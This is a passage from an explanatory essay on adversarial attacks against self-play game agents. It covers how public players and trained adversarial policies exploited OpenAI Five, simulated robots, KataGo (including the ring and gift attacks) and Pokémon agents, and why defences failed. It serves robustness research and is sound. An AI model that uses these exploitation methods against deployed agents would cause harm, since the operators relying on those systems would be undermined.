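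After Arena, Brockman said that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The results support him. If someone had published a simple trick that worked for anyone, weaker teams should have started winning repeatedly. Apart from the team with ten wins, 28 teams had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won only once. GamesBeat gives the average solo rating of the players who beat Five as 6,500, far above that of most players.

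It's harder to say how much of this improvement over 2017 came from the training. A trick that gains an early kill or a single tower can decide a 1v1 game, but in a 5v5 game it leaves the opponents plenty of time to recover. OpenAI wrote in 2017 that such issues "aren't exploits at all" in 5v5. The public also had to assemble a team of five and choose from only 17 heroes, which limited what they could try.

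The ten consecutive wins show more about how exploitable Five was than the overall win rate does, because exploitability depends on the best counter-strategy, not the average team's performance. Even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team was probably much better than Five or had found a method that worked repeatedly against it. Neither OpenAI's paper nor the press reports describe how the team played. Other teams had little chance to try the same approach, because Arena closed after four days and OpenAI had already announced that it was retiring Five from competition.

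## Opponents trained to find such weaknesses

The visitors in Seattle searched for the bot's weaknesses by hand. Starting in 2019, researchers automated the search by training one agent to beat another. They could then repeat the games under controlled conditions and check why the losing agent lost.

### How researchers make an adversarial policy

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) describe the method in *Adversarial Policies*. They take a finished agent, the victim, and freeze its policy so that it stops learning. They then use reinforcement learning to train a new agent against it, with a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. The new agent's policy is called the adversarial policy. The new agent can play the victim any number of times but has no access to the inside of the victim's network.

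Freezing the victim makes the adversary much easier to train. In self-play both sides keep changing, so a tactic that works may stop working. A frozen victim is in effect part of the environment, so the adversary can practise one tactic against it until it works. The adversary also doesn't need to become good at the game in general. Its win rate is a minimum estimate of how exploitable the victim is, because a better adversary might win more often. For the same reason, a failed attempt to train an adversary doesn't prove that the victim is safe.

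Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries to find weaknesses in simulated robots that OpenAI had trained by self-play. Szymon Sidor, who worked on the Dota bot, helped create the robots. The robots had practised against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

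In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it.

The other games gave mixed results. Adversaries also did well as goalkeepers in a penalty shoot-out. In sumo, a robot loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did poorly when both robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues think this is because a four-legged robot has fewer joint positions for its opponent to observe, and so fewer ways to confuse that opponent.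 Four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, and the experiment does not rule out that explanation.

### The masked victim

The adversary might have won 86% of its games by lying in the runner's way rather than by confusing it. To check, the researchers hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the runner's information about its opponent's position with fixed values from a typical start of a game. They left the adversary's policy unchanged.

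| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The mask hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, as one would expect, since it is hard to dodge an opponent you can't see. Against the adversary, the runner lost 86% of the time without the mask and won 99% of the time with it. The adversary's body was still there, following the same policy, so it can't have been much of an obstacle. It must have been winning through its effect on what the runner observed. If it had been winning by blocking more skilfully, the mask should have helped it, as it helped the ordinary blocker.

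Strange behaviour usually beat a victim only if training had selected it for its effect on that victim. Gleave and colleagues also tried an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. The random opponent produced activity in the victim's network almost as unusual as the adversary's. Yet both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, although they won up to half in the penalty shoot-out. These results fit the failed courier rush of 2017 and support Sahni's doubt that random variation in training can replace an opponent who picks a strategy because it works.

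Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

### The attack on KataGo

The robots were much worse at football and sumo than people are, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023; first version 2022) tested a far stronger victim, KataGo. It was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and had also learned by self-play.

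KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. They estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary started with a random network. It trained first against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions that searched further ahead. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which the robot adversaries could not do with their victims.

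The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. With its search switched off, KataGo passed too early, while the scoring rules favoured the adversary, and lost 99.9% of games. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which also worked when KataGo was searching.

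In Go, players take turns to place stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new attack works as follows:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. In one game that the researchers analysed, this took more than 100 moves.
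3. The adversary captures the whole ring, which wipes out KataGo's enormous lead.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In the analysed game, KataGo could still have saved the ring as late as move 189, with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a much larger share than the robot adversaries needed.

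David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the weakness comes from how the network counts the empty points next to a group. It uses this count to evaluate whether the group is safe, and it seems to get it by passing information along the connected stones. In a ring the information can keep circulating, so the network may count the same points repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so the network would seldom have lost self-play games because of this error. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation by changing one or two stones to break a ring while leaving the real state of the game almost the same. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. The test served roughly the same purpose as the mask did for the runner, although it does not prove that KataGo miscounts in the way Wu suggested.

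### Winning without playing well

The ring adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice rank. It planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

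KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversary. These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, because the players can't be ranked so that the stronger reliably beat the weaker. This is evidence that the adversary doesn't win by playing better Go, since an agent that did would beat amateurs too. Wang and colleagues discuss the hope that such cycles largely disappear among very strong players, and these results count against it.

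People can carry out the attack without a computer. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against the strongest bot on the same server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players later used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

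### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that a small share of its self-play games, at first fewer than one in a thousand, started from positions with rings. Over the following months, the original adversary almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

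In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of Wu's defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | How the new adversary won | Its win rate | Victim's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Gifted stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
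| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 42% | 65,536 |
| Different type of neural network | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids, so missing information is unlikely to explain the mistake.

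For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final version could beat all the earlier adversaries but remained vulnerable to new ones. The adversary with the 81% win rate used less than 5% as much computing power as its victim. To a human player, its rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. The defence did help, since this adversary's win rate fell to 4% when the victim searched 4,096 positions per move.

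The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes small neighbouring areas of the board and gradually combines them. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but could still be beaten with rings. They suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, but they did not test this by training a Go program another way.

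They also found that any one fixed attack was easy to defend against. This supports Brockman's prediction about the Dota bot for each tactic taken separately, but gives much less reason to expect that learning one tactic would protect the bot against a variation on it.

The same difficulty has appeared in other games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a defence called PATROL in the strategy game StarCraft II. PATROL worked against a single known attacker but failed when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them. Finding weaknesses is also getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which an agent plays badly, without training an opponent.

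### Go in 2026

Beating a Go program by conventional play is very different from exploiting its weaknesses. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. In the second game, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he chose a long, complicated opening that used up much of the board and then protected his lead. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. The best human player thus needed two stones to beat KataGo by conventional play, whereas the expert on Wang's team could give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win. The versions and time limits differed, but hardly by enough to explain that gap.

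In August the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 0–3 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and people then found they could copy the weak programs' messy play, even when giving nine stones. This closely matches the history of the ring attack. Ke's remark suggests the weakness survives in current programs, but he described no particular game, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024.

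### Pokémon

Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, measured exploitability in competitive Pokémon, where each player brings a team of six creatures and both sides choose their moves simultaneously. They trained agents on sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams and tested the highest-rated agent from each set. All four agents had learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against themselves or a pool of earlier agents, but this training left weaknesses. An exploiter that also started from imitation of human play reached a win rate of about 100% against each of them within three million training steps, even though chance affects damage and whether moves hit.

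Angliss and colleagues do not report how the exploiters did against anyone else, so some of their success may have come from playing better in general rather than from exploiting weaknesses. The study had no equivalent of the mask to separate the two. When the agents themselves all used the same single team, their results formed a circle. One beat a second 83–17, the second beat a third 83–17, and the third beat the first 62–38.

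The researchers also let people play their best agent. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. It played noticeably worse in certain situations, and strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. The paper gives no figures for this adaptation, so it's hard to compare it with that of the professionals who practised against the Dota bot.

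### How this compares with 2017

None of the four main papers here cites the 2017 defeats. Gleave and colleagues mention OpenAI Five as a success for self-play. The only Dota research cited in the KataGo and Pokémon papers is OpenAI's later paper on OpenAI Five, and Tseng and colleagues cite none. The parallel between these papers and the 2017 defeats is therefore drawn in hindsight. Gleave and colleagues called adversarial policies a "previously unrecognized problem", although visitors to a Dota tournament had found something very similar two years earlier.

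The set-up in Seattle was much the same, since the visitors faced a fixed policy and could retry as often as they liked. At least one of their tactics, dragging the creeps away, probably won by putting the bot in situations unlike those it had trained on.

But the visitors already understood the game and could reason about what the bot might fail to defend. An adversary that starts from a random network has to learn everything by trial and error, which is partly why the ring attack took the equivalent of more than 2,000 days of processor time on a single graphics chip. People can also miss weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before their adversary did. Like the Dota professionals, most of those players wanted practice or analysis and had little reason to look for weaknesses. Still, a trained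 adversary might well have found more gaps in the Dota bot than the visitors did in their 1,000 games.

A bigger difference is that the 2017 games had no control condition. Nobody hid the player from the bot to see whether the bot would then defend its tower. OpenAI's estimate of the bot's last hits on an empty lane is the closest thing to a control, but the bot's own creeps were still in that lane, so the estimate can't show whether the missing creeps or the player's strange position caused the failure.

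No one checked for non-transitivity by trying the same tactics on people. Creep dragging would probably show it, because it should fail against a competent human. The early speed items are more doubtful, since they may be a good opening against anyone, and landing several razes in a row is good play against any opponent.
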